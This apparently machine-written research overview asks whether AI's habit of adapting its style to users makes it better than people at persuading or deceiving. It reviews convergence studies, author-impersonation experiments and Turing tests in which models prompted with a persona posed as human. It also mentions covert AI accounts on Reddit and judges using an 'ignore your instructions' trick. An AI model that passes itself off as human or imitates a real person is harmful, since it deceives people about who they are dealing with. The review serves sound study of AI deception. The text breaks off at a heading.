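# Whether adapting its speaking style to each listener makes AI better than people at persuading or deceiving

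## What style adaptation is and how its effect can be tested

Style adaptation means changing the words, tone, formality or sentence structure of a message to suit a listener while keeping its content the same. People do it constantly, mostly without noticing. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also do it. They write in whatever style a user asks for, and they drift toward the user's own style. Because these models now discuss politics, sell things and give advice, researchers have asked whether this ability makes them better than people at changing minds or leading others to believe something false.

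A pharmacy recalling some tablets could write to one customer, "hey, heads up, the tablets you got last week are from a bad batch. stop taking them and drop them back at the pharmacy." It could write to another, "The tablets you bought last week come from a faulty batch. Please stop taking them and return them to the pharmacy." A third might get, "We regret to inform you that the tablets you purchased last week belong to a defective batch. Kindly discontinue use and return them to the pharmacy." All three messages give the same facts and instructions, but they differ in register, the variety of language that fits a situation.

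Other ways of fitting a message to its reader look similar but change more than the style. Content tailoring uses personal data to choose different facts or arguments. For example, if the pharmacy's records show small children at home, the message might add that the tablets are dangerous to toddlers. Stance matching expresses agreement with the reader's views, as when the message opens by agreeing with a customer who thinks most recalls are overblown. It can be done in any style, even formal legal prose. A persona prompt tells a model to speak as a particular kind of person, such as a nurse with twenty years on the wards. This changes the style but tends to change the content too, since a nurse has credentials, anecdotes and opinions.

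Studies often fail to separate style from stance and persona, sometimes for good practical reasons. In *Why Are You Arguing With Me?* (Buckley McMahon, 2026), people debated a chatbot that either matched their language or deliberately mismatched it. Both versions always argued against the participant, so the effect of matching could not be confused with the effect of agreement. Persona was harder to control. The mismatching chatbot wrote such unnatural replies in early trials that Buckley McMahon gave it two characters to choose from, an unemotional analyst who kept to evidence and a formal policy advisor who talked about outcomes for society. The matching chatbot had no such character. An analyst who keeps to evidence probably makes different arguments from a chatty debater, so a difference in results between the two conditions may not be due to style alone.

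### How a language model takes on a style

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the preceding text. It draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. This same procedure produces both style and content. If the preceding text is terse, lower-case and full of slang, tokens that continue in that style become more probable, because casual messages mostly drew casual replies in the human writing that developers train these models on. The user's own wording therefore works as a style instruction, even though the user didn't intend it as one.

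A persona prompt also works by adding text to the start of the model's input. Fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) changes the model's internal weights, so the shift in style carries over into every later conversation. Brandt (2025), in *Navigating the Synchrony–Stability Frontier in Adaptive Chatbots*, describes another method, which leaves the weights alone and adjusts the probabilities of the next token while the model is writing.

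Brandt also built a system designed to adapt its style. Software scores each user message on eight features of style, including informality, sentiment, average sentence length and the proportion of function words (such as pronouns, articles and prepositions). A policy sets a target style for the reply. A fixed rule turns that target into plain-language instructions, which the software appends to a standing prompt before the model writes.

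But models also shift their style without any such machinery. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, gave sixteen models the opening turns of existing dialogues and had them write the next ones. The replies generally resembled the other speaker's latest turn more than random lines from the same collection did. This is linguistic convergence, in which one speaker's language becomes more like the other's during a conversation. Models with instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that turns a raw text predictor into a usable chatbot, generally converged less than the raw versions. Blevins and colleagues suspect that the mechanism is very different in humans, which seems right, since predicting the next token doesn't require a wish to be liked.

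### What people gain by matching each other

The social psychologist Howard Giles argued in 1973 that speakers adjust their style to whomever they are talking to. *Language, Communication, and Intergroup Relations* recounts that the leading approaches in sociolinguistics and psychology at the time treated such variation as noise. Giles's idea grew into communication accommodation theory, which *New directions for, and panaceas arising from, Communication Accommodation Theory* (Giles, Markowitz and Clementson, 2025) summarizes as an explanation of when, how and why people adjust to one another in conversation, and how the recipients respond. Speakers can converge on the other person's style, diverge from it, or maintain their own. The standard explanation is that people converge largely to win approval, but also to be understood, as when someone speaks slowly and clearly to a listener who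 is hard of hearing.

The psychologists Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod offer a competing account that doesn't depend on motive. They argue that hearing a phrase activates it in memory, which makes people more likely to reuse it. That is arguably closer to what a language model does.

The best-known evidence that matching someone's words benefits the speaker comes from a Dutch restaurant. In *Mimicry for money* (van Baaren and colleagues, 2003), a waitress repeated the orders of half her customers word for word, and those customers left significantly larger tips than the rest. According to Loose Wire Blog's *Copy the customer, get a bigger tip* (2003), which summarises a news report in *Nature*, the other customers heard a cheerful phrase such as "Coming right up!", and repetition almost doubled the average tip, to nearly 3 guilders (about $1.20). This difference could mean that repeating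 orders raised tips or that not repeating them lowered tips, so a second experiment added a baseline, the average tip from before the study began. Customers whose orders were repeated also tipped more than this baseline.

Repeating an order also reassures the customer that the waitress heard it correctly, which might raise the tip by itself. In another tipping study, by van Baaren in the *Cornell Hotel and Restaurant Administration Quarterly*, servers confirmed some orders by paraphrasing them and others by writing them down in front of the customer, but word-for-word repetition still earned more in tips. *The chameleon effect in customer relationship management* describes a later restaurant experiment by Kulesza and colleagues, in which copying a customer even once raised tips.

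In *Does it pay to imitate?*, Lelonkiewicz, Pickering and Branigan (2021) are not convinced by the original result. The 2003 paper reports no check that, apart from the repetition, the servers behaved the same way in both conditions. A waitress might have said less to the customers she was not copying and seemed curt. This objection is hard to dismiss because she had to know which customers she was copying.

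Lelonkiewicz and colleagues ran two experiments in which participants took turns naming pictures with an online partner. Some pictures had two common names, such as "eraser" and "rubber". The partner was a program, which on the critical turns displayed either the participant's own word or the alternative. Copying made no difference among the 155 people in the first experiment or the 147 in the second. In the first, participants rated the copying partner 5.60 on a nine-point scale and the non-copying partner 5.57. They also put about the same amount into a shared pool of money, 25.9 credits out of 40 with the copying partner and 25.5 with the other. Lelonkiewicz and colleagues acknowledge that typing picture names to a stranger may not have felt like a social encounter. The experiments also tested only the copying of single nouns, which is much narrower than adapting a whole speaking style.

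In 2002, Kate Niederhoffer and James Pennebaker took a different approach with language style matching (LSM), a score from 0 to 1 for how similar two speakers' rates of function words are. Ireland and colleagues (2011) report in *Language style matching predicts relationship initiation and stability* that neither the speakers nor trained observers can detect this matching. In three experiments, Niederhoffer and Pennebaker found no significant correlation between matching and how well conversations were rated, according to Buckley McMahon. They suggested that matching goes with engagement more than with rapport. Engagement is also high in arguments. A 2017 study by Bowen and colleagues fits this reading, since closer matching went with less positive emotion when couples discussed a strain in their relationship and with more when they discussed one partner's own troubles.

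Other researchers have found that people whose function words match tend to like each other. *Three explanations for the link between language style matching and liking* raises the possibility that the similarity was there before they started talking. If so, adapting to someone's style mid-conversation would not necessarily make them like the speaker more.

Tips and liking are not the same as persuasion, but a few older studies come closer to measuring it. Aune and Kikuchi (1993) reported that people agreed more with a persuasive message when its language resembled their own, though this was a correlation. *Where is the love?* (van Baaren, Janssen and colleagues, 2009) describes an experiment by Bailenson and Yee (2005) in which participants rated a virtual-reality figure as more likeable and more persuasive when it copied their head movements than when it moved differently. However, people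 can rate a speaker as persuasive without changing their minds. The human research gives a reason to look for an effect of style, but little basis for estimating its size.

### The three claims behind a "yes"

If style adaptation is to make AI better than people at persuading or deceiving, all of the following must hold:

- AI adapts its style more than people do, or does it better.
- A message in an adapted style persuades or deceives more than a message with the same content in an unadapted style.
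- This extra effect accounts for AI's advantage over human speakers.

Each of these can be false even if the others are true. A model could mirror every user's style perfectly without becoming more persuasive. Or mirroring could help a little, but the model could beat a champion debater or a professional canvasser for another reason, such as producing more facts per minute or knowing the listener's age and politics.

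Testing the effect of style adaptation requires comparing an adapting model with both human persuaders and the same model with adaptation switched off. In a hypothetical example, the adapting model moves listeners 10 points on a scale, the non-adapting version moves them 9, and people move them 6. The adapting model's advantage over people is 10 − 6 = 4 points, and adaptation accounts for 10 − 9 = 1 of them, or a quarter. A test that compared only the adapting model with people would measure the 4-point advantage but not how much of it came from adaptation.

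Getting that figure means switching off adaptation and nothing else, which is hard. Brandt achieves this only in part. The standing prompt is identical in every condition, and only the appended style instruction varies; in the non-adaptive condition, it tells the model to keep its own consistent, friendly style. This makes the instructions comparable, but not necessarily the replies. A model told to sound warm may replace a statistic with an anecdote, which changes the content as well as the style. A stricter method would be to fix the arguments first and then rewrite them in several styles. That is easy enough for a single message but much harder in a live conversation, where each reply depends on what the listener has just said. The boundary between style and content is also blurry. One of Brandt's eight style features is the share of emotional words, which can be raised only so far without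 making an emotional appeal.

### Measuring persuasion and deception

Most experiments measure persuasion by asking people for the same rating twice. Buckley McMahon's participants used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate their agreement with statements such as "Technology could never replace teachers", debated the chatbot for up to five minutes, then rated their agreement again. Movement toward the chatbot's side counts as positive. If the chatbot argues against the statement, someone who moves from 70 to 62 scores +8, and someone who moves from 70 to 75 scores −5.

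People's ratings shift once they start thinking about a topic, even without a persuader, so a before-and-after difference alone doesn't measure persuasion. A control group, whose members give the same two ratings without hearing the persuader, shows how large that shift is. If listeners move 8 points and the control group moves 2, the persuasive effect is 6 points. Comparing two chatbots with each other shows only which of them moved people further. If one converges and the other diverges, a gap between them cannot show whether matching helped or mismatching hurt unless the study also includes a chatbot that maintains its own style as a baseline.

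The meaning of an effect in "points" depends on what was measured. On a 100-point slider, a 6-point effect means that the average rating moved 6 steps. In a study of behaviour, such as signing a petition, an effect of 6 percentage points means that six more people in every hundred signed. Some researchers instead report odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. If 50% of listeners sign after hearing a person and 60% after hearing an AI, the odds rise from 1 to 1.5. The same result can therefore be reported as a 50% increase in the odds of signing or a 10-percentage-point increase in the share of people who signed.

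A null result is evidence only against effects large enough for the study to detect. Lelonkiewicz and colleagues planned for 144 participants per experiment, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores spread). They would most likely have missed an effect a fifth as large. Their experiments are therefore evidence against a sizeable benefit from copying words, but provide little evidence about a small one, which could still matter to a system with a very large audience.

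Deception here means leading someone to a false belief, either about the world or about who is speaking. Calling contaminated tablets safe deceives people about facts, while passing off a program as a pharmacist deceives them about identity, even if the message gets every other fact right. Researchers can test for the first kind by checking whether people end up believing the wrong answer, and for the second by asking them who they thought they were talking to. A notice that the speaker is an AI corrects the belief about identity but does not correct a false claim about the tablets.

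A familiar style might make a false factual claim easier to accept, but someone still has to make the claim. When the deception is about the speaker's identity, the style itself can be the false evidence. For example, in the second picture-naming experiment, Lelonkiewicz and colleagues wanted participants to go on believing that their partner was human, so they had the program send a short self-introduction about dancing, swimming and Indian food. They left out some spaces and used erratic capitals so that it would look as if a person had typed it.

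## How far chatbots drift toward their users' language

Records of real conversations can be used to check whether AI adapts its style more than people do. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, measured how much ChatGPT and its users converged toward each other's style in WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations that users agreed to share. The sample contained up to 5,000 conversations of two to ten exchanges in each of eight languages (English, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, Russian, Chinese and Turkish). For comparison, Blevins ran the same measurement on two English collections of conversations between people. DailyDialog contains everyday dialogues by English learners, and the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus contains chat logs from a technical support channel for the Ubuntu operating system.

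The measurement takes one feature of language at a time, such as negation (words like "not" and "never"), and compares two probabilities:

convergence = P(reply has the feature, given that the message had it) − P(reply has the feature)

If a chatbot uses a negation in 30% of all its replies, but in 51% of its replies to messages that contain one, its score is 0.51 − 0.30 = 0.21. A score of zero means the other person's wording made no difference, and a negative score means the speaker moved away from it. Subtracting the overall rate prevents habitual use from raising the score. A chatbot that put "not" into every reply would always match a user who wrote "not", but its score would be 1 − 1 = 0.

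Blevins calculated this for nine classes of function words and for the 100 most common nouns in each collection. Where possible, the noun list included only words with at least one synonym, so that using the same noun as the other speaker was to some degree a choice. The English results were as follows:

| Who is adapting | Function words (average) | Negations only | Nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, to its users | 0.068 | 0.213 | 0.442 |
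| Users, to ChatGPT | 0.035 | 0.081 | 0.141 |
| People in DailyDialog | 0.036 | −0.005 | 0.132 |
| People in the Ubuntu logs | 0.020–0.022 | 0.011–0.012 | 0.103–0.104 |

On average, ChatGPT converged more than its users in all eight languages. It converged about twice as much as they did on function words and about three times as much on nouns. Users adapted to ChatGPT much as people adapt to each other, except that they followed its use of negations more closely.

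The noun result, though the most dramatic, is weak evidence about style. The English list includes "code", "file", "error" and "company". If someone asks how to recover a deleted file, any useful reply will mention the file, whatever its style. Requiring that each noun have a synonym doesn't help much, because a reply that switched to "document" would be confusing. A chatbot can also stay on topic without matching the user's style. *Shared Meaning, Separate Styles*, a conference abstract from August 2026, covers 148,484 conversations with AI from mainland China and Hong Kong. It reports that meaning converged in about 77% of cases and language diverged in about 57%, with the AI doing most of the accommodating.

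Message length could also explain some of the gap in noun scores, because a long reply is more likely than a short one to contain any particular noun. In a later set of WildChat conversations, the median user message was 18 words long and the median chatbot message was 271. The chatbot's long answer about the deleted file will almost certainly include the word "file", while the user's follow-up may just be "that didn't work". Comparison with the human conversations doesn't rule this out, because their messages are short too. By Blevins's token counts, an English WildChat exchange is about ten times as long as an Ubuntu one.

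For very common function words, longer replies probably lower the score instead. Nearly every long reply contains a preposition, so the base rate is close to 1 and the score has almost no room to rise. That may be why ChatGPT scored only 0.022 on prepositions, barely above its users' 0.018. The function-word figures are smaller than the noun figures, but they are better evidence that the chatbot follows its users' style.

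### Does the pattern hold for newer models?

The WildChat conversations that Blevins used came only from two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In *Who Accommodates Whom?*, Chen, Guan and Jeong (2026) studied a later model, GPT-4o, using 1,319 English conversations of at least five exchanges from a newer release of WildChat. They measured how often each message used ten kinds of function word, rather than just whether a feature was present. They then compared each chatbot reply with the user message before it and with a random user message from another conversation. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, replies were 0.068 closer to the chatbot's own user than to the random one. Users' messages were 0.037 closer to their own chatbot's replies than to random ones. These numbers are almost identical to Blevins's only by coincidence, because the scales differ, but in both studies the chatbot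 adapts nearly twice as much as the user.

The chatbot also adapted immediately. The gap was 0.171 for the first reply, then stayed around 0.068 for the next ten. This makes sense because the user's opening message already influences the first word of the reply. Chen and colleagues add that custom instructions or stored memories, which aren't in the records, may have enlarged the first gap. Users adapted more slowly, and only in their use of words like "I" and "you". Blevins found no consistent build-up on either side, but the two results are compatible because people who adapt to each message at a steady rate can still grow more alike over a conversation.

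Topic also affects this comparison, because the random messages came from conversations about other things. On the user's side, the gap was 0.055 in conversations about coding but only 0.018 in those that fitted none of the topic categories. For a human comparison, Chen and colleagues used recorded telephone calls between strangers. Callers' function words were slightly *less* like their partner's than like a random caller's. Chen and colleagues don't conclude from this that people converge less than chatbots do, because the calls were spoken and the typical turn was 11 words long.

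### Putting a model in a person's place

In WildChat, users mostly ask and chatbots mostly answer. A fairer comparison has a model and a person write the same turn of the same conversation. Blevins and colleagues did this in the sixteen-model experiment described earlier, comparing each model's replies with the original speaker's lines. The dialogues came from three sources (DailyDialog, film scripts and radio interviews), which gives 16 × 3 = 48 comparisons per feature.

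For function words and message length, they used the formula behind language style matching (LSM):

LSM = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

Here a and b are the two speakers' rates for one class of words. If personal pronouns make up 6% of the message and 4% of the reply, LSM for that class is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. Equal rates give 1, and if only one speaker uses the class, the result is 0. The overall score is the average across classes.

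In 38 of the 48 comparisons, the models reused the previous speaker's words significantly more than the original human speaker had. They also matched the length of the previous turn more closely in 30 of the 48, partly because the researchers cut replies off at 40 tokens, which kept the models from writing the long answers that chatbots usually give. For function words, the models converged more than the human speaker in 5 to 27 comparisons, depending on the word class.

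The instruction-tuned models converged less than the raw versions, which often brought them closer to human behaviour. The exception was names and other proper nouns, which instruction-tuned models repeated more than people did. Larger models tended to converge slightly less than smaller ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Some of the matching was probably accidental. The largest raw Llama model, for example, used fewer quantifiers (words like "some" and "many") than people did, whether or not the previous speaker had used one. Most human turns in DailyDialog contain no quantifier, so a model that rarely uses them will look well matched. The instruction-tuned Gemma models, by contrast, used conjunctions more often than people did, which lowered their match with speakers who used few. A score for a single class of words can therefore reflect how often a model generally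 uses those words as much as how it responds to the other speaker.

The models also partly stayed in character, which can make them match their partner less closely. On most features, their first reply was more like the earlier lines of the character they were replacing than the lines of the person they were answering. The same was true of the human replies.

### Converging without sounding alike

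Durandard, Dhawan and Poibeau (2025), in *Language Style Matching in Large Language Models*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion, partly from the same data. They calculated LSM over whole conversations, including 29,037 English ones from WildChat. The average match between user and chatbot was about 0.68 for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In a second collection, covering 25 models, the models' averages ranged from 0.63 to 0.72. Human conversations usually score between 0.83 and 0.94, according to the guidance for the word-counting software they used. By this measure, chatbots match their users poorly, and bigger models do no better than small ones.

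The two findings are compatible because they use different measures. LSM measures how alike two speakers sound, including any likeness that was there from the start, while Blevins's score measures how far one speaker responds to the other. For example, a chatbot whose words are normally 4% personal pronouns might rise to 6% when talking to someone at 12%. It has clearly converged, but the LSM is only 1 − 6/18 = 0.67. A friend who uses 10% pronouns with everyone would score 1 − 2/22 = 0.91 with the same person without adapting at all. Blevins's score is therefore the better measure of whether AI adapts more than people do.

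The comparison with human conversation is also rough, because people often use chatbots to write code or translate text, and a command followed by a page of output is not much like a chat between friends. Durandard and colleagues warn that LSM scores depend heavily on context.

They also explained the LSM calculation to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and told it to score as high as possible, which raised its average across three sets of prompts from 0.64 to 0.67. Adjusting the model's next-token probabilities as it wrote raised the average to 0.71. That was still below the usual human range, so this fairly small model kept much of its own style even with explicit instructions.

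### Imitating one person on purpose

A chatbot can drift toward a user's style without matching it closely enough to pass as that user. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) tested how well six models could imitate the writing of 400 ordinary people. They gave each model five samples of a person's writing and a summary of another text by the same person, and asked it to write that text in the person's style. A classifier then judged whether the result and the real text had the same author. On real human texts, this kind of classifier was right 88% to 91% of the time.

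The researchers also ran four of the models without any samples, giving them only the summary. For GPT-4o, the share of texts that the classifier accepted as the real person's was:

| Type of writing | Summary only | Summary and five samples |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 93% | 95% |
| Emails | 85% | 96% |
| Reddit posts | 57% | 64% |
| Blog posts | 8% | 19% |

Given samples of a person's writing, GPT-4o produced news articles and emails that the classifier almost always accepted as that person's. But the classifier also accepted 93% of the news articles when the model had never seen the journalist's writing, so it must have been judging largely by subject matter or the standard form of a news story. Samples raised the acceptance rate by only 2 percentage points for news, compared with about 11 points each for emails and blogs. Even with samples, GPT-4o's blog imitations failed about four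 times in five. Giving models more samples, up to ten, made little difference. Wang and colleagues conclude that models struggle most with informal writing, which is also the kind that varies most from person to person.

*PersonalBench* (Sawant, 2026) found that models changed their style to suit each blogger they imitated, but stayed within a range that was recognisably their own. The study used software that scores how likely two sets of texts are to share an author. Among the 50 bloggers studied, posts by the same blogger had an average similarity of 0.756, and posts by two different bloggers 0.626. The best imitations scored only 0.508 against the target blogger's posts, compared with 0.484 for text the model wrote with no information about the blogger. A random stranger's writing was therefore closer to the target's than the model's imitation was. Yet the software would rate two imitations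 of the same blogger as more alike than two imitations of different bloggers about 92% of the time. Sawant, an independent researcher, tested only two open models of moderate size, so stronger models might get closer.

Chatbots may get closer to a person's style by copying that person's sentences. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) tested six newer models, including GPT 5.2, Claude Opus and Gemini 3 Pro, on product reviews by 100 Amazon customers. They chose reviewers with consistent styles, which turned out to be the easiest to imitate, but most of the models still fell short. Gemini 3 Pro came closest, but it copied sentences and phrases from the samples far more than human reviewers repeat themselves. Such copying may be enough to fool a relative, but it doesn't show that the model can say something new in that person's style.

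These failures mostly concern simple prompting. In *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026), Zeng and Nini report that GPT-4o could not consistently get past the kind of software that forensic analysts use, even with genuine writing samples in its prompt. More elaborate methods can do better. According to Gupta and Ishihara, Alperin and colleagues (2025) got up to 78% of impersonations past such software with strategic attacks that used open models, and other researchers have succeeded by fine-tuning on one person's writing. People may also be easier to fool than software. Gupta and Ishihara cite two studies in which readers failed to notice that a model was imitating an individual author. Wang and colleagues ran no large test with human readers.

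### Adapting more and adapting better

None of these imitation experiments included people attempting the same task. They compare a model's imitation with the target's own writing, which most human mimics would probably also fail to match. So they show that prompted models imitate imperfectly, but not that they imitate worse than people. The convergence studies do include people, and the chatbots in them often adapt more than the people do, at least on the words the studies count. These studies only cover models up to GPT-4o and Gemma 3, so how far the chatbots of late 2026 drift is unknown.

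A chatbot can also adapt more without adapting well, because good speakers choose what to match and when to stop. If a customer writes "this isn't working and nobody will help me", a reply full of "not" and "can't" raises the convergence score, while a calm "Let's fix this now" lowers it. Among the classes of function words, ChatGPT followed its English-speaking users most closely on negation, but we can't tell from the score whether that was tact or just repetition. That depends partly on how users react to being matched, which has to be tested in experiments with people.

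## Persona prompts and being taken for a human

A chatbot that can't pass for a particular blogger may still pass for a person, because someone talking to a stranger has no earlier writing to compare. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, measured how often this happens and how much it depends on how researchers tell the model to talk. They used a game that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges text messages with an unseen person and a machine at the same time. Both try to convince the judge that they are human, and the judge then picks which one is. The machine passes if judges do no better than guessing.

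The test is harder for the machine when the judge talks to both a person and a machine. In a two-party test, the judge talks to one partner and can compare it only with a general idea of how people write. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports a two-party test in which judges took GPT-4 for a human in 54% of chats, but took actual humans for humans in only 67%. A judge who tends to assume that partners are human raises the machine's score in a two-party test, whereas a judge in a three-party test can't call the machine human without also calling the person a machine.

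For the three-party test, Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played four rounds as the judge and four as the human partner. The screen looked like a messaging app, with the two chats side by side and a limit of 300 characters per message. The machine's replies were briefly delayed, with longer delays for longer messages, so that their speed wouldn't reveal which partner was the machine. The analysis covers 1,023 games, which lasted up to five minutes and had a median of eight messages.

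### The same model with and without a persona

Two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, each took part in a Turing test under two prompts. Both prompts told the model that it was in a Turing test and that its goal was to convince the judge it was human. They also gave it the rules of the game, a description of the screen and some recent news. One of them, the persona prompt, added a character to play, an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. It also steered the model toward short, casual messages and allowed it not to know things.

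Each percentage below is the share of games in which the judge picked the machine as the human, so guessing would produce 50%.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

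ELIZA is a 1960s chatbot that follows hand-written rules. Jones and Bergen included it to check that the judges were trying, since careless judges would have picked it as the human about half the time.

Adding the persona to the prompt raised the rate at which GPT-4.5 was taken for a human by 37 percentage points (141 games without the persona, 254 with it) and LLaMa's rate by 18 points (123 games without, 247 with). Each model had the same goal under both prompts, so the persona made the lie more convincing without making the model more willing to lie.

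GPT-4o was tested only without a persona, so its 21% should be compared with the 36% GPT-4.5 scored without one, rather than the 73% it scored with one. The 21% therefore doesn't show that GPT-4o was a much weaker model. In an earlier two-party test, judges took GPT-4o with a persona for a human 77% of the time.

Like any persona, this one changed content as well as style, so the 37 points are not an effect of style alone. To separate the two, Jones and Bergen would have needed a third prompt that changed only the wording, without adding a character. They also chose this persona because it had done best of five prompts in an exploratory study, so an average persona would probably have a smaller effect.

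### What judges went by

When judges explained their choice after each game, they most often mentioned linguistic style (27% of reasons), such as a typo or a "humanly" turn of phrase, followed by the flow of the conversation (23%), such as a partner who kept dodging questions. Style was also the leading reason in Jones and Bergen's *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), at 35%. Few judges tested their partners' intelligence as Turing had imagined. They made small talk in 61% of the three-party games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%.

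Some less common approaches worked better. Judges were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or tried a known trick for breaking a chatbot's instructions, such as telling it to ignore everything it had been told. They were also more accurate when they decided a partner was human because the partner didn't know something. A model is trained on text about almost everything, so it has to avoid showing some of that knowledge to pass as human.

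Even judges who picked ELIZA as the human did some reasoning about how machines behave. One explained, "I don't think AI would be so rude." Judges were comparing each partner with their own ideas about people and AI, which can be wrong. This helps to explain how GPT-4.5 could win 73% of its games. Judges who saw no difference between the partners would have picked it half the time, so these judges were noticing a difference and drawing the wrong conclusion from it.

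*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), the peer-reviewed version of the work, argues that superficial tricks of grammar and vocabulary can't fully explain the models' success, because to pass, a machine has to seem more human than half of the real people it faces. This doesn't follow, because if judges treat slang as proof that a writer is human, and the actual human writes in tidy sentences, the machine can win through slang alone.

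A Finnish experiment suggests that this does happen. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, had 36 people judge ChatGPT 5.2 against human partners in Finnish, a language whose casual and formal varieties differ sharply. Judges saw both answers to each question side by side, chose which partner was human and gave a reason. In 23 cases, the judge cited colloquial Finnish in one of the answers, always as a sign of a human. These judges were right twice and wrong 15 times, and in the other six cases they were too unsure for the choice to count. One judge asked what advice the partners would give their ten-year-old selves. One answer recommended exercise and Bitcoin, and the other said not to stress about what people think. The judge ignored the advice and chose the second answer because it used slang and was missing a comma.

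Across all 178 judgements in the Finnish games, those based on language were wrong significantly more often than right. Those based on signs of a personal life, such as memories and tastes, were right somewhat more often than wrong. So the judges could detect real differences, but many relied on language, which the model was best at faking.

### Longer chats and newer models

Because five minutes gives judges little time to identify an AI, Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with chats that always ran for 15 minutes. They recruited 205 new participants from Prolific and replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, with GPT-5. With the same persona prompt, judges picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of 150 games and LLaMa in 56% of 151. ELIZA's share fell to 17%. GPT-5's rate was lower than GPT-4.5's, which could be due to the longer chats or the change of model. The replication shows that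 models given the persona prompt can still pass as human after 15 minutes, but it had no condition without the prompt, so it can't show how much the prompt contributed.

Researchers disagree about whether extra time helps judges. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues that it does, but recommends combining longer chats with a quiz beforehand and bonus payments, so any improvement under all three changes may not be due to time. In the 15-minute games, judges who exchanged more messages were no more accurate, and *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) found no significant effect of length when people tried to tell simulated group discussions from real ones.

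*A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) suggests that removing the time limit might change the outcome. It also notes that three-party tests have produced conflicting results. Jones and Bergen report that in earlier three-party tests with older models, judges identified the machine more than 90% of the time.

The Finnish games had no time limit and ran for 30 to 100 minutes. In their final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. This is limited evidence that more time doesn't help, because judges asked only about five questions each and so had little conversation to go on. The software also told the model roughly how long the human's answer was, which removed one possible clue. With so few judges, the result is compatible with a true accuracy of about two in three.

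In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out what that takes. GPT-4.5 was told that its goal was to pass, but it mostly failed until the researchers also told it how to behave. Segersven and Henttonen instead described their experiment to ChatGPT 5.2 and asked it to suggest a prompt. It proposed the Finnish persona, someone aged 18 to 35 who types quickly on a phone, sometimes leaves sentences unfinished, forgets details and avoids lists and constant friendly agreement. This is close to the persona that Jones and Bergen had found by trial and error. So at least one newer model can work out a convincing manner for itself when asked, though Segersven and Henttonen didn't test how it would have done without the prompt.

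### Passing without adapting to the judge

The experiments used the same persona for every judge, so its style was chosen rather than adapted to each listener, and a person who never adjusted to anyone could use it too. The models may also have drifted toward each judge's wording, as chatbots tend to, but they could do that under either prompt.

Comparing the two groups of judges gives a rough check on whether the persona worked because it resembled the listener. The undergraduates were 21 on average and the Prolific participants 39, so a slangy teenager should have sounded more familiar to the students. The persona raised the rate at which GPT-4.5 was taken for a human by 42 percentage points among the students and 33 among the Prolific participants, but with this many games the difference could easily be chance. For LLaMa, the two gains were nearly equal. The persona seems to have worked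 mainly because it matched a common idea of how people text, and much less, if at all, because it resembled the judge.

The comparison with human partners is also uneven, because the people in the games were being themselves while the model was playing a character chosen for its success. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that people might have done equally well if they too had received instructions to act like an introverted 19-year-old. The study didn't include people following the persona prompt, which would have been a fairer comparison, so GPT-4.5's 73% doesn't show that it is better than people at adopting a style.

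The sociologists' version of the game comes closer to comparing machines with human impostors. Before Segersven and Henttonen tried it on a language model, researchers had used it to test whether people could pass as members of a group they didn't belong to. Language consistently exposed these impostors more reliably than any other cue. Even second-generation Finnish Somalis, who had grown up in Finland, found it hard to pass as majority Finns. With ChatGPT 5.2, language misled judges more than any other cue. This is some evidence that a model can imitate a group's way of speaking better than human outsiders can. However, judges in the older games were looking for outsiders rather than machines, so they may have relied on different cues.

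The test conditions could make the models look better or worse at deception than they are elsewhere. Judges knew that one of their two partners was a machine, whereas people reading a stranger's message usually assume that a person wrote it. Users of a Reddit forum who unknowingly argued with AI accounts had no warning. A suspicious judge should be harder to fool, so success in the lab probably understates how easily a model can pass as human when nobody is looking for a machine. On the other hand, someone outside the lab can check a profile, ask a mutual friend or insist on a phone call. Models are still easier to detect in speech than in text, at least in the systems that *Human or Machine?* (2026) covers, where human judges classified about 73% of spoken dialogues correctly.

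It is also easier to pass as a human than to impersonate a particular person. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that these games involve strangers chatting by text for a few minutes, and that a convincing fictional character is not a copy of a real person. GPT-4.5 could invent a hometown and a bad week at college, and the judge had no way to check. A fraudster pretending to be the judge's brother would have to imitate the brother's spelling and also get his history right.

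The judges in these games formed a false belief about who was speaking, but nobody measured whether they changed their minds about anything else. A persona that helps an AI pass as human, such as an introverted teenager who answers in five words, would probably be bad at arguing for a pension reform. When AI systems argued against champion debaters, seeming more human was associated with being less persuasive.

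## Chatbots that mirror a user's personality or phrasing: effects on liking and trust

The Turing-test games used the same persona for every judge. Two other teams adapted a chatbot to each user and asked how people felt about it, and their results seem to conflict. People felt closer to a chatbot that shared their personality, but were less satisfied with one that kept adjusting to their phrasing.

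### A chatbot with the user's personality

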